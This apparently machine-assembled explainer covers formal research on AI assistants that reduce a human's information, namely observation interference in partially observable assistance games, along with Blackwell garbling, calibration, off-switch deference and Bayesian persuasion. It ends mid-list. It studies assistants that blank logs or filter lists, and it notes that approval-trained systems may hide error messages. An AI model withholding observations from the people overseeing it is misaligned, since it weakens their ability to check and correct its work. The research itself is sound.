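# Whether AI agents can reduce a human's information about the world, and how such effects are formalised

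## What it means for an AI to leave a human less informed

An AI assistant that acts for a person also affects what that person sees. It chooses which files to open, which results to report and how much to leave out of a summary, and some choices leave the person knowing less about the world than others would. AI safety researchers study this effect using game theory, statistics and the economics of information. They ask when an assistant has a reason to withhold information, whether the person ends up with false beliefs, and whether the loss of information harms the person. Much of this work considers assistants whose goals exactly match the person's, because this rules out a hidden goal as the explanation for the loss.

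Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can already search the web and return only a summary. They expect people to observe less and less of what such systems do.

In one example, an assistant has to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off by default. If it installs the package without turning logging on, the human's log is blank where the result would be. If it turns logging on first, the log shows whether the installation succeeded. Either way, the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment that needs the package. Running the experiment yields +1 if the package is there and −2 if it is missing, and not running it yields 0.

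Suppose the assistant leaves logging off. The human might make any of these complaints:

- She knows less than before. She used to be certain that the machine had no CUDA, and now she can only call it even odds.
- She knows less than she would have known under another action, since the assistant could have switched logging on.
- She believes something false. This complaint is open to her if, say, she took the lack of an error message as a sign of success and now feels nearly sure that the package is there.

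One of these complaints can easily be true when another is not. For example, a human who knows that installations work half the time has no false belief about the machine, even if her log is blank. An assistant that cannot switch logging on has withheld nothing from her, even though she is less sure than before about what the machine contains.

### Beliefs and observations

A state is a full description of the relevant part of the world at one moment. In this example, the state is whether the package is present. An observation is whatever a player receives from the world, such as a line in a log. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an agent's action after each history of observations and actions.

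Bayes' rule connects observations to beliefs. The human starts with a prior probability P(s) for each state s, and she knows how likely each observation o is in each state. After observing o, her probability for s becomes

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / Σ P(o | s′) P(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. Say the installer prints a warning in 90% of failed installations and in 10% of successful ones. If failure and success are equally likely beforehand, a warning raises the probability of failure to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If installations fail only one time in ten, the same warning raises it to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The likelihoods P(o | s) have to take in the assistant's conduct too. A blank log is no evidence at all if the assistant never logs anything, and strong evidence of failure if the assistant blanks out only the failures.

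A person's beliefs are calibrated when the probabilities she assigns match how often the things she believes are true. If the human is calibrated, the package is there on 70% of the occasions when she gives it a 70% chance of being there. A calibrated person may still know very little. Someone who answers "50%" after every installation is perfectly calibrated in the CUDA case but can never tell a success from a failure. A calibrated belief can also be wrong through bad luck, since one held at 90% is wrong one time in ten. The complaint about false belief is therefore best understood as a complaint about probabilities that are systematically wrong over many cases.

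### The assistance game

Researchers need a model with two agents to say what an assistant could have done instead and whether the human would have gained by it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model that most subsequent work builds on, which later researchers call the assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward at every step. The human's preferences are encoded in the reward function's parameters, θ, which only she knows. The assistant starts with a probability distribution over θ and can learn more by watching her.

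Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the assistant. In one of their examples, the two players make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The human first makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and the true value is 0.54. Two paperclips would earn the human 1.08, while one of each item would earn 1. But an assistant that reads two paperclips as a plain preference for paperclips will make 90 more, worth 48.6, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human does better to make one of each if the assistant takes this to mean that she is nearly indifferent.

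In this game, the assistant learns from the human. Both players see the state of the world, and the only difference in what they know is θ, which only the human knows. Recent papers use a similar setup. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a robot updates its belief about the human's goal by Bayes' rule after each of her actions. In the repeated games of *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human observes a preference that may change from round to round, while the assistant sees her action and the reward that follows. The assistant in such a model has no facts about the world that it could withhold from the human.

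That possibility enters with the partially observable assistance game, or POAG, in which each player may see only part of the state. Shah and colleagues had already allowed for partial observation in a definition of 2020, but according to Emmons and colleagues they did not study what follows from it. A POAG has these components:

| Component | Meaning | In the CUDA case |
|---|---|---|
| States | The ways the world can be | The package is present or absent |
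| Actions | What each player can do | Assistant: install with logging off or on. Human: run the experiment or stay idle |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The installation works half the time |
| Reward parameters | The human's preferences, which only she observes | The payoffs are fixed, so the assistant has nothing to learn about them |
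| Reward function | One function of state, actions and parameters, the same for both players | +1, −2 or 0 |
| Observations | What each player can receive | For the human: a success line, a failure line or a blank |
| Observation probabilities | The chance of each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions | With logging on, the line matches the outcome; with logging off, it is always blank |
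| Starting distribution | The probability of each initial state and parameter value | The package is absent |
| Discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of later rewards | 1, so later rewards count in full |

The assistant's policy can depend only on its own history, and the human's only on her own history and θ. An optimal policy pair is a human policy and an assistant policy that together achieve the highest expected reward. A player has private information when the other player could not work out what that player observed from their own observations.

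Private observations on both sides make the game much harder to solve. In the 2016 version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the search for an optimal pair to a planning problem for a single agent, because θ was the only private information and the assistant's belief about θ summed up everything relevant in the history. In a POAG, each player may have a long private history, which makes finding an optimal pair NEXP-hard in general, so no practical algorithm can solve the worst cases. The formal results about POAGs therefore describe optimal behaviour but leave open whether a real system would find it.

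### When one signal is more informative than another

Researchers compare signals using garbling, a concept the statistician David Blackwell introduced in 1951. A garbling is a signal made from another signal by adding noise or deleting parts, without using any further information about the state of the world. A log with its result line blanked out is a garbling of the full log, since "success" and "failure" both become a blank.

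If a yes/no signal is right 90% of the time and its answers are each flipped with probability 0.25, the new signal is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7. The first term covers right answers that were not flipped, and the second covers wrong answers that the flip corrected. At even prior odds, a person who follows the signal now guesses correctly with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9. Adding more noise cannot restore the 90% accuracy, because that would require the inverse of the flipping step, which contains negative numbers in place of probabilities.

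*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes a garbling as adding the same noise in every state. This condition matters because, if the noise could depend on the state, one could "garble" a blank log into a perfect report by writing down the truth. Garbling would then no longer show which of two records is more informative.

Signal P is more informative than signal Q if Q is a garbling of P but P is not a garbling of Q. Under Blackwell's theorem, as formulated in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026), one signal ranks at least as high as another in this order exactly when it has at least as high a value in every statistical decision problem. If Q is a garbling of P, someone who has P can add the noise herself and act as she would have acted on Q, so P is never less useful to her. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if Q is not a garbling of P, Q has a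 higher value than P in some decision problem.

*Weighted Garbling* (2024) restates the order in terms of beliefs. The more informative signal spreads the observer's posterior probabilities further apart while leaving their average at the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the 90% signal moves her belief to 0.1 or 0.9 and the flipped signal moves it only to 0.3 or 0.7, but both pairs average 0.5.

Many pairs of signals can't be ranked, because which one is worth more depends on the payoffs. One such pair is the 90% signal and an alarm that goes off after every failed installation and after half of the successful ones. With the payoffs of the CUDA case, the 90% signal is worth more. The human runs the experiment when the signal indicates success, which happens half the time, and earns an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 when she does, or 0.35 overall. With the alarm, she runs the experiment only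 when it stays silent, which happens a quarter of the time, and earns 0.25 overall. If a failed experiment loses her 20 instead of 2, the 90% signal becomes worthless, because a one-in-ten risk of losing 20 outweighs the likely gain of 1. The alarm is still worth 0.25, because its silence guarantees success. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) works through another incomparable pair, in which one channel transmits one state without noise and the other state with noise.

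A definition of lost information based on Blackwell's order is therefore strict. An assistant that replaces the 90% signal with the alarm changes what the human knows and may leave her much worse off in the decision she faces, but the alarm is not less informative than the 90% signal under Blackwell's order.

### Why free information cannot hurt a single decision-maker

For one person deciding alone, a standard theorem holds that free information never lowers expected utility. Let u(a, s) be her utility from action a in state s. Without an observation, the best she can do is

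V₀ = max over a of Σ P(s) u(a, s).

If she sees o before choosing, she can pick a different action for each observation, and her expected utility is

V₁ = Σ P(o) × [max over a of Σ P(s | o) u(a, s)].

V₁ cannot be smaller than V₀, because the human can ignore what she observes. If she takes the action that gives V₀ after every observation, she gets exactly V₀, since her posterior probabilities average back to her prior. Choosing the best action after each observation cannot do worse. In the CUDA case, a human with a blank log would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 from running the experiment, so she stays idle and gets 0. With the log on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average.

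The proof assumes that the observation takes no time, money or other resources to obtain and read, that she uses correct probabilities and chooses the best action given them, and that nobody else changes their behaviour because she has the information. The last assumption fails in many games. Emmons and colleagues cite the known result that new common knowledge can leave everyone worse off when players have competing interests. The players in an assistance game have no competing interests, but the second player's actions affect what the first one sees, so the single-agent theorem does not establish whether more information can leave them worse off.

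### Why the loss needs a comparison

Entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty. For a belief that gives each state s the probability P(s), it equals −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), measured in bits. With two possible states, a belief at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 belief has about 0.47 bits, and certainty has 0.

A single observation can raise the human's entropy. When installations fail one time in ten, her entropy starts at 0.47 bits, and a warning from the 90% signal takes her to even odds, or 1 bit. But warnings come only 18% of the time. In the other 82% of cases she becomes almost certain of success, with about 0.1 bits left, so her expected entropy falls to about 0.26 bits. For any calibrated observer and any fixed state, an observation never raises expected entropy, because the observer's posteriors average to her prior. Entropy is a concave function, so its average over several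 beliefs cannot exceed its value at their average.

Garbled signals obey this rule too, as the CUDA case shows once the installation is over and the human waits at even odds for some report:

| Signal about the installation | Chance of a right guess | Expected payoff | Expected entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full result line | 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 90% accurate | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.47 bits |
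| The same, flipped a quarter of the time | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.88 bits |
| Blank | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |

An assistant that reduces a signal's accuracy from 90% to 70% removes most of its value, but the human is still less uncertain after seeing it than she was before. The loss appears only when her knowledge is compared with what she would have learned from the original signal, so a definition of reduced information has to include an alternative signal for comparison.

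Entropy also doesn't measure whether a belief is true. A human who reads a blank log as a success is almost certain, so the entropy of her belief is close to 0, as it would be if she had read the full result line. She runs the experiment every time and averages −0.5, which is worse than the 0 she would get by ignoring the log.

An AI can leave a calibrated human knowing less than before in one way, by changing the world rather than the signal she receives. Before the assistant touched the machine, she was certain that CUDA was absent. The attempt to install it raised her uncertainty from 0 bits to 1, because it replaced a known state with a random one. Reading the log afterwards could only lower her uncertainty. Few people would object to uncertainty created by the action itself, since almost any useful action with an uncertain outcome produces some. Emmons and colleagues exclude it from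 their notion of observation interference by comparing only actions that have the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward. Installing CUDA with logging on and installing it with logging off are two such actions. Both work half the time, but the human can find out whether the installation worked only if logging is on.

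## How an assistant that shares the human's goals can hide observations

Emmons and colleagues find that an assistant with the same reward function as the human sometimes has to hide something from her that it could have shown without giving up anything else. This can happen when the assistant knows something useful and has no direct way to tell her.

### When an action counts as interference

Their Definition 3.2 compares the actions open to the assistant at one moment. An action is observation-interfering if the assistant has some alternative that meets both of these conditions:

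- In every state, the alternative leads to the same next states with the same probabilities and earns the same immediate reward.
- Whatever the human does at that moment, the alternative gives her a more informative signal about the state, in Blackwell's sense.

Under Definition 3.3, a policy interferes at the action level if it has a nonzero probability of taking an interfering action after at least one history.

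The first condition distinguishes hiding information from accepting less of it to get a better result. Suppose the assistant had a second way to install CUDA that works 90% of the time but never produces a log. The human's best choice would then be to run the experiment without checking, with an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The installation with logging, which works half the time, has an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing the second method leaves the human less sure of the outcome but raises her expected reward. Without the first condition, this choice would count as interference.

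The condition requires exactly the same effects, so whether an action meets it depends on what the modeller includes in the state. Switching logging on writes a file to disk. If the state included the disk's contents, the two installations would have different effects, and leaving logging off would no longer meet the definition. Anyone applying the definition to a real system first has to decide which effects are too small to include.

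### When the assistant has no private information

In the CUDA case, installing the package with logging off is an interfering action that also lowers the expected reward. In the optimal policy pair, the assistant switches logging on and the human sees any errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with learning from human feedback, where a system earns reward for the human's approval and may have a reason to hide error messages.

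Theorem 4.2 generalises the example. In any POAG where the assistant has no private information, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never takes an interfering action. This condition requires that the human can work out what the assistant observed even when she sees a blank herself. If logging is off and only the assistant can read the installer's exit code, the assistant has private information and the theorem doesn't apply.

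The proof starts from any optimal pair in which neither player randomises. Such a pair always exists because the players share a reward and forget nothing. It then replaces each interfering action with its more informative alternative. The two actions have the same effects, so the world develops as before, but the human now receives a fuller signal. She garbles it herself and acts on the result as she did in the original pair. For example, if the assistant used to blank out a line of the log, she now sees the line and ignores it. The new pair earns as much as the old one, so it is optimal too.

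To do this, she has to know when the old policy would have interfered. She can work that out because she can reconstruct everything the assistant saw, and its policy is deterministic. An assistant with private information might hide a line in some situations and show it in others that look identical to her, so she would not know when to ignore the line.

A further difficulty arises when the garbling is random. Say the old signal flipped a yes/no answer a quarter of the time. The human could imitate it by tossing a weighted coin when she reads the true answer and remembering the result. If she instead tossed again before each later decision, she might act on "yes" once and "no" the next time, which could not have happened under the old policy. But policies in a POAG depend only on real observations and actions, so they can't depend on a remembered coin toss. Emmons and colleagues prove that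 she doesn't need to remember it. At each step, she can calculate from her history how likely each remembered result would be and randomise her action accordingly. Every course of events then has the same probability as if she had remembered.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result under a looser condition. In the game, an assistant can carry out a proposed action, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. The paper calls the assistant's observations redundant if they depend on the state only through what the human observes. For example, a noisy copy of the human's log is redundant, even though she can't tell exactly what the assistant saw. The paper proves that an assistant with redundant observations can always wait for her decision without losing expected reward.

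Theorem 4.2 concerns optimal pairs, so it assumes the human plays as well as possible. The assistant can have other reasons to interfere when the human's choices are noisy or don't reveal her preferences.

### Filtering a package list

In Example 4.3, a human has asked for a list of the CUDA versions that she can install. There are ten versions. Some are available, and some of those are compatible with the other software on the machine. She can see which versions are available, but only the assistant can see which are compatible, so it has something to tell her. Before she reads the list, the assistant may remove any versions from it, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions. Removing nothing is the only action that doesn't interfere. The human then tries to install one version and earns 1 if it is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

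The effect is easier to see with three versions. The human doesn't know in advance which of them are available. Suppose that all three are, and that exactly one is compatible, with each equally likely to be the one. If she picks at random from the list in front of her, her expected reward depends on what the assistant removed:

| What the assistant removes | Versions on the list | Expected reward |
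|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1/3 |
| One incompatible version | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both incompatible versions | 1 | 1 |
| Two versions chosen at random | 1 | 1/3 |

The full list gives the human no evidence about compatibility, so she can only guess. The filtered list contains only the version that works. Removing two versions at random would hide just as much but wouldn't help her choose, because the selection wouldn't depend on what the assistant knows.

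Removing versions counts as interference here only because she was unsure which ones were available. If she had already known that all three were available, she would have learned nothing new from the full list, so shortening it would not have reduced her information.

Proposition 4.4 states that in some POAGs, every optimal policy pair requires the assistant to take interfering actions. In the game with ten versions, at least one version is always usable, so the filter always earns the maximum reward of 1. An assistant that never interferes has to show the full list every time, and the human will then sometimes choose an incompatible version.

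Emmons and colleagues use two definitions of naive behaviour to show that the result doesn't depend on a secret code between the players. A human observes naively if her policy would be a best response to some assistant that never interferes. For example, she takes a thermometer reading of 37 degrees as the temperature and doesn't look for a message from the assistant in it. She acts naively if she takes the option with the best immediate reward whenever her choice can't affect the state. The human in the package case does both. She picks a version from the list as if nobody had touched it, and it works.

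She may still form false beliefs. If she takes the filtered list at face value, she makes the right choice but concludes that all the missing versions are unavailable, although three of them are in the repository. If she knows that the assistant filters the list, she doesn't make this mistake, and her beliefs can remain calibrated.

### Telling the human directly

The assistant in this example removes versions because it can't tell the human which ones work. In Theorem 4.5, the assistant can also send the human a message with each action. The message arrives intact and affects neither the state nor the reward, and there are enough possible messages for the assistant to report any observation it might have made. Under these conditions, every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant takes no interfering action.

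The proof reuses the argument for Theorem 4.2. The assistant reports its whole observation at every step, so the human again knows everything it has seen. She can then work out when the old policy would have interfered and can garble the fuller signals herself. A simpler solution in the package case is for the assistant to leave the list complete and add that version 2 is the compatible one.

*The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, treats observation interference and the off-switch problem as consequences of the same framework, and the off-switch game shows what a channel can be worth. In one example from Garber and colleagues, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows which of the two versions its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running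 the code pays as follows:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| System version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for approval and can't report what it knows, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The best policy pair without communication has an average payoff of 1.75, with the assistant running code for version 1.0 without asking and waiting for approval of code for version 2.0. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had, she would run the code exactly when it fits, for an average payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2.

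Garber and colleagues also prove that more communication never reduces the expected reward of an optimal pair, but a channel too narrow for a complete report can make the assistant defer to the human less often. Communication that improves the shared reward therefore may not leave the human with more control.

Theorem 4.5 also assumes that sending messages doesn't reduce the reward. Suppose each message in the three-version example lowers the reward by 0.01. A full list with a message then yields 0.99, while the filtered list still yields 1, so interference is optimal again. Emmons and colleagues discuss a similar drawback when the assistant has to learn the human's preferences, since asking her before every decision would be cumbersome.

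The players also have to understand each other. Emmons and colleagues note that optimal pairs sometimes depend on a shared communication protocol. A human who can't interpret the assistant's report is back to one chance in three, whereas the filtered list helps her even if she doesn't know an assistant is involved. Neither obstacle seems large for an assistant that converses in ordinary language and could mark the compatible versions on the list, so private information alone gives it little reason to remove the others.

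There is also a computational argument for communication. If the two players share all their private information, finding an optimal pair of policies becomes a single-agent planning problem. Such problems are PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but probably easier than the NEXP-hard problem that players with separate information face.

### Judging the whole policy

The package example appears to conflict with the theorem that free information can't hurt a single decision-maker, because the human does better with a less informative list than the one she could have had. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by changing what they compare. Definition 3.2 treats each removal on its own, as if the assistant would have made it whatever it had seen. But the filter removes a version only when it is incompatible, so the removal itself carries information.

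Definition 4.6 accounts for this by comparing rules for a whole time step, where a rule fixes the assistant's action for every history it might have by then. A policy interferes at the policy level if, at some step, another rule would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but make the human's next observation more informative about the state. This must hold whatever policy the human follows. The comparison keeps the assistant's behaviour at earlier steps the same.

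Suppose each version is available with probability 1/2 and compatible with probability 1/2, independently of everything else. The full list shows exactly which versions are available, but each listed version has only an even chance of being compatible. Every version on the filtered list is certain to work, but a version missing from it is unavailable with probability only 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3. Each list contains information that the other lacks, so neither is a garbling of the other. A human who only wanted to know what the repository offers would prefer the full list.

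In this variant of the game, no other rule is more informative than the filter either. Suppose only version 2 is available, so the human sees either version 2 or an empty list. To be as informative as the filter, a rule must show her version 2 if it is compatible, or she could not distinguish this case from one in which nothing is available. If version 2 is incompatible, the rule must give her an empty list, or she would confuse it with a version that works. The assistant can't see which versions are available, so it must treat version 2 the same way in every other case. The same reasoning applies to each version, so only the filter meets these requirements. The filter therefore interferes at the action level but not at the policy level. Removing two versions at random interferes at both levels, because the human could produce the shortened list from the full one by deleting two entries herself.

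Every POAG has an optimal policy pair in which the assistant doesn't interfere at the policy level (Theorem 4.7). Emmons et al. describe this as extending the classic result on the value of information to several cooperating agents. Bassan et al. and Lehrer et al. had previously studied the value of information in games where all players move once, at the same time. In a POAG, one player can learn from the other's actions, so hiding a version can convey information.

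The proof again lets the human garble a fuller signal herself, but it can't simply replace each policy with a more informative one. There are infinitely many policies, since the assistant can randomise, and each replacement might have a more informative replacement of its own. The proof avoids an endless series by building the assistant's policy one step at a time:

1. Hold the earlier steps fixed and collect every rule for the current step that belongs to some optimal pair.
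2. From this collection, choose the rule that leaves the human with the lowest expected entropy about the next state, assuming that she picks her own actions at random. Such a rule exists because expected reward and entropy vary continuously with the policy.
3. No rule in the collection is more informative than the chosen one, because a more informative signal would have left her with strictly lower expected entropy.
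4. No rule outside the collection is more informative either. If one were, and had the same effects, the human could garble its signal and earn the optimal reward, so it would have been in the collection.

A policy chosen in this way can still hide a great deal at the level of individual actions. Emmons and colleagues describe a thermometer that shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better evidence about the temperature and can overwrite the display with any number. If it always enters its own estimate, the human learns more than she would have from the original display. But each overwriting action, taken alone, counts as interference because it replaces a rough reading with a fixed number.

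The theorem also guarantees only that some optimal policy avoids policy-level interference. For example, an assistant might see whether a door is locked and be able to either report this or show a blank screen. If neither player's actions nor rewards depend on the door, both policies are optimal, but showing the blank screen interferes at the policy level. Training for reward alone would give the assistant no reason to prefer the report.

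### Problems with the definitions

In an appendix, Emmons and colleagues write that their definitions ignore what the human already knows, the first of several defects they list. If she has seen which version of Linux the machine runs, and the version can't change, hiding it from her later may still count as interference. The definitions also wrongly don't count it as interference if the assistant replaces new and useful information with the Linux version she already knows, when it has no way to show her both, because neither signal contains the other. Correcting the definitions would require a model of what the assistant believes about the human's past observations.

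Definition 3.2 has another defect: it compares an action only with other single actions. Suppose one command installs a package from one of two servers at random and reports nothing, while two other commands each install it from a particular server and report which one. Neither of these two has the same effect as the silent command, but choosing between them by coin toss does, and it would give the human more information. The definition does not capture this case unless it also covers mixtures of actions.

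The definitions also cover human actions that nobody would choose. If the human could unplug her monitor, for example, her screen would then be blank whatever the assistant did. Switching logging on would no longer be more informative for every human action, so leaving it off would no longer count as interference. Excluding such actions requires deciding which human behaviour is plausible, and Emmons and colleagues see no obvious boundary. They regard all these defects as minor because correcting them would not change their main results. The defects would matter more to someone using the definitions to audit a real assistant.

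A more serious gap is that neither definition mentions the assistant's own observations. Suppose a machine is in one of two equally likely conditions and the assistant has to guess which, with a shared reward of 1 for a correct guess. It can first run a quick test, which is right 90% of the time and shows its result to both players, or a thorough test, which is always right but shows its result only to the human. She cannot pass the result on. The assistant has no private information, since she sees everything it sees. Choosing the quick test counts as interference, because the thorough one would tell her more and has the same effect on the state and the immediate reward. But the players earn 0.9 on average with the quick test and 0.5 with the thorough one, so every optimal pair interferes.

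This case contradicts Theorems 4.2, 4.5 and 4.7 as worded. The human can't make up for the loss by garbling her own signal, because the assistant is the one who lacks the information. A natural fix is to compare only actions that also leave the assistant's observations unchanged. The package example already meets this condition, since the assistant sees which versions are compatible no matter what it removes.

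The guarantee that some version always works creates a smaller problem in the ten-version game. The ordinary filter never shows an empty list, so the assistant could show one to signal that version 1 is the only compatible version, and filter as usual otherwise. A human who knew this rule could reconstruct the filtered list by reading an empty list as "version 1". She would also learn that the other nine versions are incompatible, which she couldn't tell from a filtered list containing only version 1. Under a literal reading of Definition 4.6, the ordinary filter is therefore policy-level interference, although Emmons and colleagues conclude that it isn't. The rule with the empty list is also optimal, but a human who didn't know it would see no versions and could only guess.

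## Why a human who knows the assistant's policy stays calibrated

An assistant that blanks out a log line leaves the human with less evidence, but she need not draw a false conclusion from what remains. Emmons and colleagues therefore call this "interference" rather than "deception". They conclude that a human who knows how the assistant behaves can allow for the tampering. She ends up less certain than she could have been, but the probabilities she assigns still match how often things are true.

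They set this out in two propositions and two remarks:

- **Proposition 2.2:** If the assistant follows a fixed policy, and the human knows both this policy and the specification of the game, she can form calibrated beliefs about the state of the world at every step.
- **Proposition 2.3:** If the players repeat the game and the assistant changes its policy between rounds, she can still form calibrated beliefs, both about the world and about the assistant's future policy. She has to know the game, the first policy and the rule by which the policy changes.
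- **Remark 2.4:** Both propositions hold even if the assistant interferes with her observations.
- **Remark 2.5:** Both also hold if she has only a prior over the assistant's possible policies, provided that this prior is calibrated.

These results describe what the human could work out from what she knows. They make no claim that people actually reason this way.

### Treating the assistant as part of the environment

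A person alone in a partly hidden world can track its state by applying Bayes' rule after each observation, a method called Bayesian filtering. To do this, she needs to know how the state changes and how likely each observation is in each state. An assistant complicates this because its actions also affect what happens next, and those actions depend on observations only it has made.

The proof of Proposition 2.2 solves the problem by treating the assistant as part of the environment. The human tracks an expanded state, which contains every state of the world so far, everything the assistant has observed and the assistant's latest action. She can't see most of this, but she can assign probabilities to it. At each step, she does the following:

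1. For each expanded state that she considers possible, she uses the assistant's policy to look up how likely it is to take each action.
2. She multiplies this by the probability of the next state of the world and by the probability of what the assistant then observes.
3. She multiplies the result by the probability of the observation that she herself has just received.
4. She rescales the results so that they sum to 1, and adds up all the expanded states that share the same current state of the world.

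Steps 1 and 2 amount to the formula

π(a | o₁, …, oₜ) × T(s′ | s, h, a) × O(o′ | s′, h, a),

where π is the assistant's policy, o₁ to oₜ are its observations so far, a and h are the actions of the assistant and the human, s and s′ are the current and next states, and o′ is what the assistant observes next. Shah and colleagues and Desai had earlier used the reverse construction, which places the human inside the environment so that the assistant faces a single-agent problem.

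Remark 2.4 follows because the calculation treats all actions alike. Blanking out a log line is one more action with a known probability and a known effect on what the human sees. For Proposition 2.3, the human applies the update rule between rounds to get the assistant's next policy, then proceeds as before. Emmons and colleagues give no separate proof of Remark 2.5, but the same method works if she also treats the policy as something she can't see. Each observation then changes her beliefs about the world and the assistant together.

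The proof as written has a gap in step 3, which uses the probability of the human's observation given the state and the actions but ignores any further link between her observation and the assistant's. Suppose an installation has worked with probability 1/2, and the human and the assistant read the same gauge, which is right 90% of the time. The gauge reads "success", so she should be 90% confident that the installation worked. The assistant then turns on a green lamp, as it does whenever the gauge reads "success", so the lamp adds no new evidence. But the formula treats the lamp as a second, independent gauge and puts her belief at 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.99, which would make her overconfident even though she knows the policy.

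The gap is easy to close, because the expanded state already contains the assistant's observation. In step 3, she has to use the probability of her own observation given the assistant's observation as well. If the assistant randomises and its later choices depend on its earlier ones, she also has to keep track of all its past actions, not just the latest. Proposition 2.2 holds with these two changes.

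### What calibration guarantees

If the human uses the right probabilities, her belief in a state after a given history equals the share of such histories in which the state holds. Her beliefs therefore have no systematic error that an outsider could correct by, for example, raising all her 70% beliefs to 80%. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, points out that calibration lets a person predict how many events will occur but not which ones.

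Calibrated people can also differ in how much they know. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100% chance of rain on the wet days and 0% on the dry ones. The other forecasts 50% every day and is equally well calibrated. They also cite a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does, without knowing anything about it.

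The two forecasters differ in their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). The first scores 0 and the second 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures how far each forecast is from the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score measures how much the weather varies among those days, so lower is better. The second forecaster's entire score comes from refinement, because half of the days with a 50% forecast are wet and half are dry. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces the need to measure refinement as well as calibration to work by DeGroot, Fienberg and Dawid around 1980.

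The human in Proposition 2.2 is calibrated, and because her belief takes account of everything she has observed, no other use of the same observations would have a lower expected Brier score. But she can't recover information that never reached her. If the assistant interferes at the policy level, her calibration score stays at zero, but her refinement score may be higher than necessary.

### A prosecutor and a judge

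*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) contains the best-known example of a well-calibrated person whose information is limited by someone else. A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She earns 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor earns 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the full outcome, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. His choice corresponds to the assistant's policy in Proposition 2.2.

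If the investigation revealed the truth every time, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with a test that reports guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. This test reports guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge's belief after a guilty report is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. At this belief she expects the same payoff from either verdict, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then convicts. In the other 40% of cases, she knows the defendant is innocent and acquits.

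She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test for this purpose. He can't push the rate higher. Her estimated probability of guilt has to average to the prior of 0.3, and she convicts only if it is at least 0.5, so she can convict at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time.

| What the judge learns | Her belief in guilt | Expected entropy | Refinement score | Convictions | Just verdicts |
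|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 in every case | 0.88 bits | 0.21 | 0% | 70% |
| The result of the prosecutor's test | 0.5 in 60% of cases, 0 in 40% | 0.6 bits | 0.15 | 60% | 70% |
| The truth | 1 in 30% of cases, 0 in 70% | 0 bits | 0 | 30% | 100% |

The judge is calibrated in all three rows, and the prosecutor never gives her a false belief. Compared with no report, the prosecutor's test reduces her uncertainty by about a third but doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. She no longer acquits the guilty defendants, who make up 30% of the total, but she convicts the same number of innocent ones. Full disclosure would give her 0.6 bits more information than the test does, and three more correct verdicts in every ten.

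The prosecutor withholds information because he wants convictions and the judge wants justice. If he shared her payoffs, he would disclose everything, since full disclosure always leads to a just verdict. Players in an assistance game share their payoffs, so the example doesn't explain why an assistant would interfere. It does illustrate how knowing another player's policy can keep beliefs calibrated. The proof of Proposition 2.2 doesn't use the reward function, so a human who knows the policy stays calibrated whatever the other player wants.

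Kamenica and Gentzkow stress that their result depends on the prosecutor being unable to distort or conceal an outcome once he has it. They give examples where this is realistic, such as a school's fixed grading policy and drug trials whose design a company must register in advance. In these cases, the receiver can learn the policy and rely on the sender to keep to it.

### The assumptions behind the result

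For the human to stay calibrated in the way that Emmons and colleagues describe, she has to meet five conditions:

1. She knows the assistant's policy or has a calibrated prior over its possible policies.
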